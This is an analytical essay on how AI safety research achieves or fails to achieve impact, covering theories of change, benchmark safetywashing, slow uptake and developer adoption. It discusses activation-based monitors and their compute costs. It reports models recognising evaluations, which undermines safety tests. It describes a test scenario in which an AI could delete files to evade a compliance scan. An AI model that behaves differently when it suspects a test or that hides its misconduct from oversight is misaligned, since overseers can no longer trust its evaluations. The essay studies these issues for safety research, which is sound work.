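# Routes to impact in AI safety research: when excellent work is valuable and when it is not

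## What a route to impact is

AI safety research studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, from criminal misuse to the loss of human control over AI systems, and how people might prevent it. The work includes pure mathematics, experiments on language models and studies of regulation. Most of it appears as papers, which other researchers judge as they would any science. A *route to impact* is the chain of steps by which a piece of research would change what happens in the world. Many authors call this a "theory of impact" or a "theory of change".

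An invented case shows why the route to impact needs separate attention. Three university researchers spend fourteen months building a lie detector for language models. It reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes an answer, and flags those that match a pattern typical of deliberate falsehood. On freely available models of moderate size, the detector catches 94 of 100 planted lies and raises few false alarms. The statistics are sound and the code runs. Reviewers at a leading conference rate the paper highly, and 150 later papers cite it. But the detector needs a fresh set of hand-labelled lies for every new model, and it slows each reply by a third. Engineers at two AI companies read the paper but don't use the detector. No regulator hears of it. The later papers list it under related work and build on less demanding methods. Four years later, nobody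 has run the detector on a model in public use.

The paper was worth a good deal as science, but it did nothing directly to protect against harm from AI. It may have helped indirectly, since one of the three researchers learned to design experiments and now leads a team elsewhere. Judging them in hindsight can also be unfair, because a sensible bet can lose. But they never asked who would run the detector or what that person would have to give up to do so, and they could have found out in the first month. *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide from Effective Thesis, which advises students on research topics, makes the general point that research can be accurate, well written and on an important topic, and still do little for the world if it could inform nobody's actions.

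### Terms

Research has *technical excellence* when it is correct, rigorous, original and clearly reported. The lie-detector paper had this but lacked a *user*, meaning a person or body that would have to act on the result, such as the team that trains a company's models, a regulator or another researcher. Stanford's *Unlocking Research Potential* advises scholars to name the intended user or beneficiary when planning a project. A key question in Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* is who needs to act differently for change to happen.

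*Uptake* means that a user acts on a result, rather than only reading or citing the paper. Effective Thesis lists six conditions for useful research: it should be accurate, clearly written, relevant to important topics, relevant to important decisions, easy for decision-makers to use, and seen by them. A paper can meet all six without anyone acting on it.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if nobody had done the research. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, asked its scholars what they would have done if the programme had not existed. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another 24% would have done alignment research alone, and 13% would have done it with a mentor. The programme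 can take credit only for the difference it made to each person, which may be small for someone who would have had a mentor anyway.

*Sign* is whether the net effect of a piece of work is good or bad. Safety research can have a capabilities externality, a side effect that makes AI systems more capable or speeds their development. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) report a small one from their own work in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They and their colleagues built a set of text adventure games to measure whether AI agents behave morally, and to finish the experiments in reasonable time, they modified a widely used software library so that it generated text faster. Faster generation helps anyone who works with language models, for any purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika judged the harm slight on counterfactual grounds, because other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

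### The five links

For a result to lower risk, five things have to hold:

1. The result is true.
2. It bears on a failure that matters.
3. Someone able to act on it does act.
4. They act in time.
5. The same thing would not have happened anyway.

For a finding to count as true here, it has to hold beyond the models in the experiment, since it may fail for the models that companies release a year later. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire for researchers writing safety papers has a box for findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions, have not been demonstrated on leading-edge models or tasks, or change with small adjustments to the training settings.

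The link between a result and a failure that matters is often the most speculative part of the route. One of the questionnaire's worked examples is adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on the most misleading small changes to each picture so that such changes stop fooling it. Its connection to catastrophe is an analogy. An advanced AI system that pursued a flawed measure of what people want would find the measure's flaws much as an attacker finds the changes that fool a classifier, so a defence against attackers might one day protect the measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the mathematical distance researchers use to define a "small change" to a picture may be irrelevant to that problem, but they expect the general method to carry over if someone finds a suitable distance.

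Researchers quickly adopted adversarial training as a baseline for later work, but most people who deploy classifiers did not adopt it, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, makes training more expensive and is harder to implement. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that most real-world image classification did without it, although cheaper versions might change that. In *What is the theory of change behind writing papers about AI safety?*, Kajus (2025) asked readers of the forum LessWrong whom such papers were supposed to reach. Esben Kran replied, from personal impression rather than a count, that papers do help companies make their models safer, but that this is "probably rarer than people imagine".

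Bad timing can keep even a widely liked result from having an impact. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. After that point, a new safety feature costs more to add, and sometimes designers cannot add it at all. A result that comes early may still be useful later, because decision-makers in a crisis turn to ideas that already exist, which may include a method that has gone unused for years.

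Some of a project's impact, but not all of it, would usually have happened without the project. If a rival group would have published the lie detector the following spring, the project's contribution was to make the detector available some months earlier. This is why the next researcher to join a crowded problem can contribute less, however important the problem is.

If any one of the five links breaks, the work loses its direct value, so a route made of fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to succeed as a whole. All five links can also hold for a result that makes matters worse, because they don't cover whether the impact is good or bad.

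The chain is a simplification, and Hendrycks and Mazeika object to treating it as anything more. They argue that accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and that requiring each paper to show a direct link to some failure would exclude work whose effect is real but diffuse. Examples include work that makes a safety feature cheaper or improves a field's safety culture. Such research still needs people to act differently, but there may be many of them, each contributing a little, and the researcher could not name them beforehand.

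*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes an even less direct route to impact. Allan Dafoe, who works on how societies should manage advanced AI, starts from the people who will one day make the important decisions and asks what research can give them. A written answer to a specific question is one such asset. Others are advisers who know the subject, their credibility, and their connections to people in power. Dafoe guesses that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written product, though this is a personal estimate for one field and isn't based on measurement. If it is even roughly right, the lie-detector team's most valuable output may have been the researcher who now leads a team elsewhere. Dafoe adds that aiming for good research products may still be the best way to build the other assets.

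### Three claims that people run together

Advocates of thinking about impact tend to slide between three claims:

- Technical excellence is not sufficient for value.
- Researchers choose better projects when they reason about the route.
- Every project should have a stated route before it starts.

One excellent paper that changed nothing is enough to show that excellence does not guarantee impact. Individual cases cannot as easily show how often this happens, or whether the unused papers had a fair chance of impact when their authors began.

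The claim that reasoning about routes improves researchers' choices is much harder to support. A proper test would compare researchers who reason this way with similar researchers who do not, and follow their projects for years. Self-assessment is a poor substitute, because a researcher can get better at describing routes and still pick the same project. Scholars in the MATS winter programme rated their own improvement at constructing a theory of change at 1.25 points out of 10 on average, compared with 1.93 for breadth of knowledge.

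The rule that every project needs a stated route is the strongest of the three claims and the easiest to refute. One class of valuable research whose route nobody could have stated in advance would disprove it, but not the other two. People who favour explicit reasoning differ on how far to take it. Effective Thesis advises building a theory of change at the start, even for exploratory research, though it admits that the concrete effects of such work are hard to predict. The plan for such a project may simply be to do exceptional research and make sure other researchers see it. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors how their work should reduce risk but accept an indirect answer.

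### Where the idea comes from

Evaluators of social programmes used theories of change long before AI researchers did. In her 1995 article *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, the sociologist Carol Weiss argued that every programme rests on assumptions about how it will work, and that evaluators should set these out in detail and check them one at a time. Her former student Sharon Rallis remembers the article as a classic and credits Weiss with helping to create evaluation as a field.

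Weiss's example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The scheme succeeds only if they hear about it, sign up, attend regularly and absorb what good trainers teach them. Then they must look for work, suitable jobs must exist, employers must hire them, and they must stay. Any of these "micro-steps" can fail, and in practice many do. Weiss estimated that the best schemes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. In a San Diego programme that policymakers called a great success, about 6 percent more of the participants than of a comparison group had work after two years, and the gap had narrowed by the fifth. More fundamentally, even flawless training will not help much if young people lack jobs because the local economy offers none. The lie-detector paper was in a similar position, with good work at one step and nobody responsible for the others.

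Weiss gave four reasons for the method. It directs scarce evaluation money to the assumptions that matter, and it lets evaluators combine findings from different programmes. It also reveals disagreements between colleagues, as when a preschool teacher offers children unconditional affection but the supervisor wants them to earn approval by learning their numbers. Evidence about a programme's underlying theory may also influence policy and public opinion more than evidence about outcomes alone. Patricia Rogers found in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a decade after a later chapter by Weiss, that the method had become commonplace and was often used simplistically.

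Weiss wanted evaluators to follow a programme as it unfolded and find the step that failed. AI safety researchers more often write the chain before the work begins, to choose or justify a project, and if nobody revisits the chain, its steps go untested. Dafoe was using "theory of impact" for AI governance by 2020. In the MATS winter programme of 2023–24, former scholars graded each newcomer's research plan, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. For the 2025 programme, *Apply to MATS 8.0* specifies a plan that contains a theory of change and a threat model or risk factor, meaning an account of where the harm would come from. The 2026 announcement, *Applying to MATS*, describes a project proposal or research plan as the first milestone "in the past". The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, includes a "Theory of Change" line in its entry on pragmatic interpretability,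 which applies simple tools for examining a model's internal workings to concrete safety problems.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. The standard questions included which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change (its route to impact) was, and whether it could backfire. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The most popular answer was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, with six in favour and two against. McLean lists several uses for it: auditing models for deception before release, monitoring them for dangerous changes while they run, finding out what caused a public failure, and checking whether fears about scheming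 AI match what happens inside real networks. These uses depend on different people. An audit helps only if a developer or regulator is willing to hold back a model that fails it, whereas a finding about what networks contain may only have to change other researchers' minds.

A handful of respondents thought people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of impact. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who favoured building good institutions for basic science, said of the request for a theory of change, "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to". Ngo thought understanding helps in ways nobody can predict before having it. We can't tell from the interviews how widespread that view is, because McLean chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the influential Machine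 Intelligence Research Institute took part.

### Who does the research

The length of a route depends heavily on the researcher's employer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have their own safety teams, and a researcher there may only need to convince a colleague, but works under the company's deadlines and may not be free to publish. Researchers at non-profit organisations have to persuade somebody outside, usually a developer or a government. Some non-profits do this by testing models before release. Kran thought this was where papers most often helped developers directly, and named Apollo Research as an example. Officials are the nearest users of work from government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so its findings can reach policy quickly if ministers want to act.

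University researchers have more freedom to choose a problem, and the most direct users of their work are usually other researchers. Many more academics might build on a safety result published today than in the past. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", while Naomi Saphra of Harvard now calls safety a "super, super hot topic".

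Theorists have the longest route to impact, wherever they work. Some of them study agent foundations, the mathematics of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals. *How theory can help AI safety*, written from inside that field, admits that it is very hard to see how papers on category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics, would change what programmers at OpenAI type. It still says that researchers in the field need at least some account of how their work would lead to an application.

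## The argument that excellence is not enough

The case for looking beyond quality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research lowers the risk from AI only by changing what someone does.
2. Technical excellence secures only the first link in the route to impact, which is that the result is true.
3. The other links often fail for excellent work.
4. So technical excellence is not sufficient to lower the risk.

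The conclusion would follow even if the other links failed only occasionally, but how often they fail determines how much it matters. Researchers could reasonably concentrate on quality alone if one excellent paper in fifty went unused, but "just do good work" would be poor advice if forty in fifty did.

### Testing the premises

"Someone" in the first premise could be, for example, an engineer who changes how a company trains its models or a researcher who reads about a dead end and avoids it. Even a study showing that a feared failure doesn't happen lowers risk only if people then put their effort somewhere more useful. On this broad reading, the premise is hard to deny but requires little. The researcher needn't know who will act or when, so the premise allows for discoveries whose use nobody could have predicted.

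Knowledge has value in itself, as people who object to this argument usually point out. A proof of why neural networks perform so well on data they have never seen would be a great achievement even if nobody ever used it. But if a donor gave $300,000 to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the money produced that proof but left the chance unchanged, the donation would not have achieved its purpose. The argument is consistent with the objection because it doesn't claim that unused research is worthless.

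The second premise is overstated. Technical excellence includes clear reporting, which makes a result easier to use, and originality, which means that nobody had the result before, though somebody might have found it the next year. Excellence therefore helps somewhat with uptake and the counterfactual. It does much less to make a result relevant to a failure that matters or available in time.

A defender of excellence could answer that the best scientists also have the taste to pick important problems, and that picking well is part of being excellent. On that definition the second premise is false, but the disagreement is then mostly about what "excellent" means. A reviewer can establish that a paper is correct and new without asking whether it would help prevent a disaster. And a researcher with taste still has to find out which problems matter, which is most of what advocates of explicit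 routes are asking for.

The third premise is a claim about how often things go wrong, so it needs evidence.

### Hidden failure

A simple equation separates two ways in which a project can come to nothing:

impact = adoption × effectiveness

Adoption is how widely people use the work, and effectiveness is how much each use lowers the risk. The equation multiplies them, so if either is zero, the impact is zero. Nobody adopted the lie detector in the previous section. Five large developers might install a monitoring tool that catches crude misbehaviour but misses the kind of deception that would come before a catastrophe. Adoption would be complete, but the tool would not reduce the risk of that catastrophe.

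The monitoring tool's failure is harder to notice than a lack of users would be, because the team behind it has users, citations and probably a second grant. Some people in AI safety call this *hidden failure*. The team may have chosen a problem with little bearing on catastrophe, its solution may not work, or it may have carried out a good idea badly. Customers tend to stop paying for a product that does nothing for them, which gives an ordinary business some warning. A developer with a useless safeguard against a disaster that hasn't happened gets no such warning.

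*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) describes a study of heart attack treatments. Drugs that dissolve blood clots became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supporting them. By contrast, doctors widely gave lidocaine preventively for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective, so a count of prescriptions would have made lidocaine look like the greater success.

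The equation is more useful as a reminder than as a way to measure impact, because neither factor has agreed units. It also leaves out what would have happened without the work. If effectiveness is negative, wide adoption multiplies the harm.

### Sound work on the wrong target

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Safety researchers use benchmarks to tell whether their methods work, so a benchmark that measures the wrong thing can misdirect a lot of careful research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether popular safety benchmarks measured safety or mainly how capable a model was.

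They took 26 chat models and collected each one's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If B_ij is model i's standardised score on test j, and w_j is the weight of that test, then

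capabilities score of model i = Σ_j w_j B_ij

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team treated anything below 40% as low. In this selection of their results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

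| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
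| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Little power-seeking or harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to depart from the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Little knowledge of use for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities. Many also correlated with the computing power used in training (83.1% for TruthfulQA). A company could therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score just from training a larger model, and could advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, and it doesn't require dishonesty. They argue that research often counts as safety research by default because a safety team released it.

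Their results on calibration show how a correct calculation can still mislead. A model is well calibrated if, when it claims 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the sum of two averages:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence, and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks towards zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time but its stated confidence is always 85%, so its calibration is worse, yet its Brier score is about 0.06. A researcher who used the Brier score to compare their calibration would wrongly conclude that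 B's was better. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure built from the first term alone.

A high correlation with capabilities suggests that ordinary commercial progress will probably improve a property anyway, so work on that property is most likely to fall short by making little counterfactual difference. The property can still matter, as truthfulness does. Negative correlations point to problems that get worse as models improve. More capable models in the sample were more sycophantic, for instance, which is a better reason to work on sycophancy than any verbal argument about its importance. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have one.

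Researchers in scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check, can fairly reply that they use sets of hard questions as a test bed. If a new method helps a less knowledgeable supervisor get to the right answer while the model stays the same, that is progress, whatever the correlation across different models. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite BBQ, a test of social bias, whose creators included questions with a clear answer only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Google DeepMind nonetheless reported scores on the clear questions as a safety result. This example is a good reason to distrust headline scores but a weaker reason to dismiss the methods.

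The correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier. Ren and colleagues expected them to change and asked developers to recheck benchmarks as training methods developed. A different problem has grown since then, as some models can tell when they are being tested. When Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. A benchmark can now be carefully built and measure something distinct from capabilities, yet still be a poor guide to what a model does in real use.

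Clinical trials can similarly fail to answer the question that matters. In rheumatology, doctors and patients want to know which of several drugs works best, but *Better prioritization to increase research value and decrease waste* reports that 80% of the relevant registered trials compared a drug with a placebo. Each of those trials could be faultless and still not help a doctor choose between two drugs that both beat a placebo.

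### Slow and missing uptake

Some AI safety researchers have said publicly that their own work will not be enough. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety, describes technical solutions for general-purpose AI as "necessary but not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI, because people must also implement the solutions and build them into effective risk management. It came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so this judgement comes partly from inside the companies. It is still only a judgement, and the document does not estimate how much good research goes unused.

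For example, incidents of non-consensual AI-generated sexual images have increased greatly, even though developers already know how to filter abusive material out of training data and companies already have tools to detect and label generated images. The main gaps are in adoption and common standards. More research is still needed, though, because people can remove the safeguards from models they download.

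Medical researchers have tried for decades to measure how long uptake takes. The often-repeated figure of 17 years on average for research to reach clinical practice is much less solid than its popularity suggests. Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that measured delays in health research, but few of them were comparable. The papers measured from different starting points, such as discovery, ethical approval or publication, and to different end points, such as a guideline or a drug reaching the market. Only one study followed research all the way into practice.

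That study, by Balas and Boren (2000), is the usual source for the 17-year figure. They got their total by adding other researchers' estimates for separate stages. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for this, the total became 17 to 23 years. Two later estimates also came to 17 years, but they don't confirm the first because, as *How long does biomedical research take?* points out, all three measured different, overlapping parts of the process.

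Balas and Boren also did their own analysis, which is more informative than the famous number. As Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) explain in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Balas and Boren took a landmark study in each of nine clinical areas and looked at how quickly doctors adopted its findings. Use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it takes 15.6 years to reach half of the patients or occasions where the finding applies. The evidence took 6.3 of those years to get into reviews, papers and textbooks. Most of the delay, the other 9.3 years, came after the evidence was where doctors could be expected to find it, which directly supports separating uptake from readership.

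Few people who cite the paper mention any of this. Thomson and colleagues looked at 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited it, and 77 of those cited it specifically for the 17-year gap.

The evidence has another limit that matters more for the third premise. The average delay comes from landmark studies, whose findings people eventually used. It shows that uptake can be slow for excellent work, but not what share of sound findings nobody ever used.

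Delay alone can greatly reduce a result's value. Morris and colleagues cite a calculation of the return on British research into cardiovascular disease. The health benefits were equivalent to an annual return of 9% on the money spent with a lag of 17 years, 13% with a lag of 10 years, and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

The medical figures don't transfer directly to AI. Drugs have to pass trials and approvals that AI safety methods do not, and a developer that wants to change how it trains a model may be able to start the same week. But the model a safety paper studied may be obsolete within a year or two, which leaves less time for delay. Delays also shrink under pressure. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asks why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and observes that an extreme crisis makes extraordinary things possible. Safety methods that no one has adopted yet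 might also be taken up faster in a crisis, provided it leaves time to act.

The evidence makes the third premise credible for AI safety but doesn't quantify its "often". Tracing what happened to each paper in a sample of technically excellent safety papers would settle the frequency, but nobody has done this.

### Why a strong route demands better research

Quality still matters, and it matters more when the route to impact is better, because people will act on the result whether it is right or wrong.

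Let u be the chance that a user acts on a result, and p the chance that the result is correct. Acting on a correct result does an amount of good B, and acting on a wrong one does an amount of harm H. If u does not depend on p, the expected value of the research is

u × [pB − (1 − p)H]

Raising p by a small amount d adds u × d × (B + H). So if an extra month of checking would raise p equally for two results, it is worth nine times as much for one with a 90% chance of being used as for one with a 10% chance. The formula also implies that acting on a result does more good than harm only if p is greater than H/(B + H). Suppose a company is considering a test of whether a new model is safe to release, and a mistaken all-clear does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The company should use the test only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

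Health services recognise this danger as well as that of slow uptake. *Developing a framework to guide the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* lists both overuse, where doctors prescribe a treatment despite evidence that it is ineffective or harmful, and underuse of treatments that work. Thomson and colleagues give the example of ivermectin, which some people adopted as a COVID-19 cure before the evidence was mature. They argue that implementers should sometimes delay on purpose, and that nobody has established the ideal speed of implementation.

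The claim that 85% of health research is wasted belongs here too, though people often cite it as if it were about research that nobody uses. It comes from *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* (2009), in which Chalmers and Glasziou divided research into four stages: the choice of question, the design of the study, publication, and the quality of the report. They estimated that roughly half was lost at each of the last three stages, which leaves 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). They rounded the resulting loss of 87.5% down to 85%.

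That calculation leaves out the choice of question and the uptake of results, so the 85% almost entirely reflects poor quality, including unclear reporting. Later authors have blurred this. *Assessment of research waste part 1*, which examined studies of calcium and vitamin D, lists studying the wrong questions among the reasons for the 85%. *Research waste of randomized controlled trials related to deep brain stimulation* stays closer to the original. It counts a trial as waste if it is unpublished, badly reported or avoidably flawed, so a perfect trial would not count as waste even if no surgeon ever acted on its results.

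The estimate has weaknesses even as a measure of quality. It draws mostly on clinical trials and assumes the result holds for other research. It treats each study as either usable or lost, although a study whose authors ignored earlier reviews may still be informative. It also depends on how the losses overlap. Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, admit that they assumed no connection between bad design and failure to publish, and defend this by saying the real connection is modest. If the badly designed half of studies were exactly the unpublished half, 25 in every 100 would survive all three stages, and the waste would still be 75%.

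Some of the damage is easy to repair. Around 60% of trial reports described the treatment well enough for a doctor to provide it. According to Chalmers and Glasziou, researchers could raise this to 90% by contacting authors and checking references. Reports of AI safety tests need similar detail, because another team can repeat a test only if it knows which version of the model the original team used, what tools the model had, how the team prompted it and what they counted as success.

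*Replication*, or repeating the test, is the most direct check on the first link in the route. Running the same code on the same model exposes mistakes in the original work. Running the same experiment on a newer model, or with differently worded prompts, checks whether the finding holds elsewhere, which is usually what a developer needs to know. When researchers repeat a study and get different results, poor reporting and unpublished studies often make it hard to work out why, according to a post on the website of the medical journal BMJ. Without the original details, a failed replication may leave everyone unsure which team to believe.

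Replication takes time that could go to new research, and the formula suggests which results to replicate first. Results that nobody will use can wait, but a result that a company is about to build into its release decisions should be independently replicated beforehand, even if the researchers are excellent and the paper has passed review. When work has a short route to a powerful user, replication is almost necessary for it to have any value.

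### Does planning the route help?

Even if excellent work often fails to have an impact, researchers may gain nothing by working out their route to impact before they start. Most lottery tickets lose, but studying the numbers doesn't help buyers pick a winner. Planning improves researchers' choices only if they can predict better than chance which projects will have an impact, and act on those predictions.

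Predictions about which projects will lower risk needn't be very good to be useful. Suppose that ten in every hundred technically excellent projects would lower risk, and that a researcher, after analysing them all, approves 60% of these and mistakenly approves 40% of the others. The approved list then contains 6 useful projects and 36 useless ones, so a project on it has a 14% chance of being useful instead of 10%. If all useful projects are equally valuable, the analysis is worth doing as long as it takes less than about 30% of the researcher's time. If the researcher approves both kinds at the same rate, the analysis is a waste of time.

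The most relevant evidence from AI safety comes from Ren and colleagues, who set out the intuitive arguments for and against several research areas and concluded that such arguments poorly predict the measured correlations with capabilities. On robustness to adversarial attacks, one side argues that a truly intelligent system would not fall for simple tricks, so progress in capabilities will solve the problem, while the other points out that optical illusions still fool people. The measurements supported the first argument for an older collection of misleading language questions, where the correlation was 81.5%, and the second for modern jailbreaks, where the correlations were negative.

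This does not test forecasting, because Ren and colleagues wrote the arguments themselves and don't report asking anyone to predict the correlations before seeing them, so there is no success rate to compare with chance. One of their distinctions did fairly well. Scores on the ethics benchmark that tested moral knowledge rose with capabilities, while scores on the two that tested how models tend to behave did not. However, they drew the distinction after seeing the results, and they warn readers not to rely on it. They recommend measuring the correlation for every new benchmark, which checks a route by experiment instead of argument and can be done before a team spends a year trying to improve scores on it.

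Medicine has better evidence that researchers lack information about what users need. Chalmers and Glasziou describe a comparison of research on knee osteoarthritis with what patients wanted studied. Only 9% of patients wanted more research on drugs, yet over 80% of the randomised trials evaluated drugs. Patients and their doctors preferred more rigorous studies of physiotherapy, surgery and ways to cope. Researchers had also assumed that pain was the most important symptom for patients with rheumatoid arthritis, but most patients said it was fatigue. Such comparisons are rare. When reviewers went through 334 studies, they found just nine that set what researchers wanted to investigate against what patients or clinicians wanted.

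These cases support asking users what they need rather than reasoning about it without them. They don't establish that trials chosen with patients' help improve more lives, because a patient can be right about which question matters and the trial can still fail. A patient with a painful knee knows something about the problem that a researcher doesn't, but no AI developer has experienced the catastrophe that much safety research is meant to prevent. Developers are therefore better able to say what they would use than what would work.

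Planning may do better than these results suggest, because one clearly broken link is enough to predict that a project will fail, while predicting success means being right about every link. The lie-detector team could have found its broken link by asking one engineer about the slower replies. Explicit planning is therefore more believable as a way to reject or repair bad projects than as a way to identify the best ones, though even this claim has not been properly tested among AI safety researchers.

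## Getting a result used by AI developers

Slow replies were only one obstacle to regular use of the lie detector. Before a frontier developer adopts an outside result, somebody at the company has to learn of it, reproduce it on the company's own models, decide that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, win approval for it and keep it working as the models change. Outsiders see little of this process, and a researcher whose idea has stalled may never hear why, but there are signs to look for.

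### From the paper to the product

Citations are the easiest sign for an outsider to check that a result is being used. OpenAI researchers, writing about models that recognise when they are being tested, cite work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that this ability has already influenced the results of safety tests. The citation shows that the finding reached a rival company, but not whether anyone at OpenAI changed a test because of it. A better sign is an engineer asking a question that only someone trying the method would need answered, such as which layer of the network to read. A company's researchers may also read about a method without it ever reaching the team that would have to run it. Outsiders can suspect this when people at the company praise the work but can't say who would run it.

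The developer then has to get the same result on its own models, which may be larger than the ones in the paper and behave differently. In Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, members of the company's alignment team list problems they would like others to work on, including monitors that read a model's activations, as the lie detector does. Anthropic considers these monitors promising, partly because a model can't easily control its own activations. But where researchers have no real examples of bad behaviour, they have to train the monitor on artificial ones, and it may then miss real cases. Anthropic wants more research before anyone relies on such monitors in products. An outsider might learn of such a failure from an engineer who reports much lower accuracy, or who asks for the data and then stops replying. Testing the method on several recent open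 models beforehand would expose some of these failures.

Sharing code and data makes results easier to reproduce. OpenAI released much of its test suite for *monitorability* (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour) so that other developers could report the same measure. Some tests depend on private or restricted data, so other developers still can't reproduce the whole suite.

Even a method that works has to be worth its cost in computing power, speed and product quality. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put the cost of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, inference being the running of a model as opposed to its training. The system works in stages. Detectors that read the model's activations run on every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated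 investigators that use more computing power. The cost of such a system is roughly

overhead = a + q × b

where a is the cost of the detectors, q is the share of activity they pass on, and b is the cost of investigating a piece of activity, all relative to the computing power the model itself uses. Suppose the detectors cost 2%, investigating something takes three times as much computing power as producing it did, and the detectors pass on 5% of activity. The overhead is then 2% + 5% × 3 = 17%. A researcher who halves the cost of the detectors saves one percentage point, while one who cuts false alarms so that only 2% of activity goes forward saves nine. An outside team that doesn't know how the developer's system works could easily spend a year on the wrong one.

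Some safety methods make a product more expensive to run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes replacing a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute, an extra cost that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". If a method is too expensive for the product, the company may still use it for research or testing.

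A safety researcher who reproduces a result usually can't decide alone to adopt a method that slows down replies for every customer. Approval is easier to get when the company also benefits. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three such benefits: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and spread partly because it made chatbots more helpful. A method with none of these advantages may not be adopted until an incident occurs or a rule requires it. The usual sign that adoption is stalling is a series of friendly replies from the company in which nobody names a date or the person who will decide.

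A result can fall out of use after a developer approves it, because developers often replace their models and rewrite the software that trains them. Someone has to retrain a monitor for each new model and notice if a software change has switched it off. Outsiders can check the *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. If a test appears in one card but not in the next two, they can ask the developer why.

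### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

One of the best-documented successes began with a test result that looked suspiciously good. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 artificial scenarios in which it could benefit from misbehaving. In one, the model played an AI assistant that had been passing a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, but the assistant could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

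According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model took a misaligned action in none of the 100 scenarios, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test. It may therefore have behaved better, become better at spotting tests, or both.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers set out to distinguish between these explanations. They first compared the finished model with a version from earlier in its training, using a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable kind of content. On the misalignment tests, several of the features that had grown most were related to fake or fictional material.

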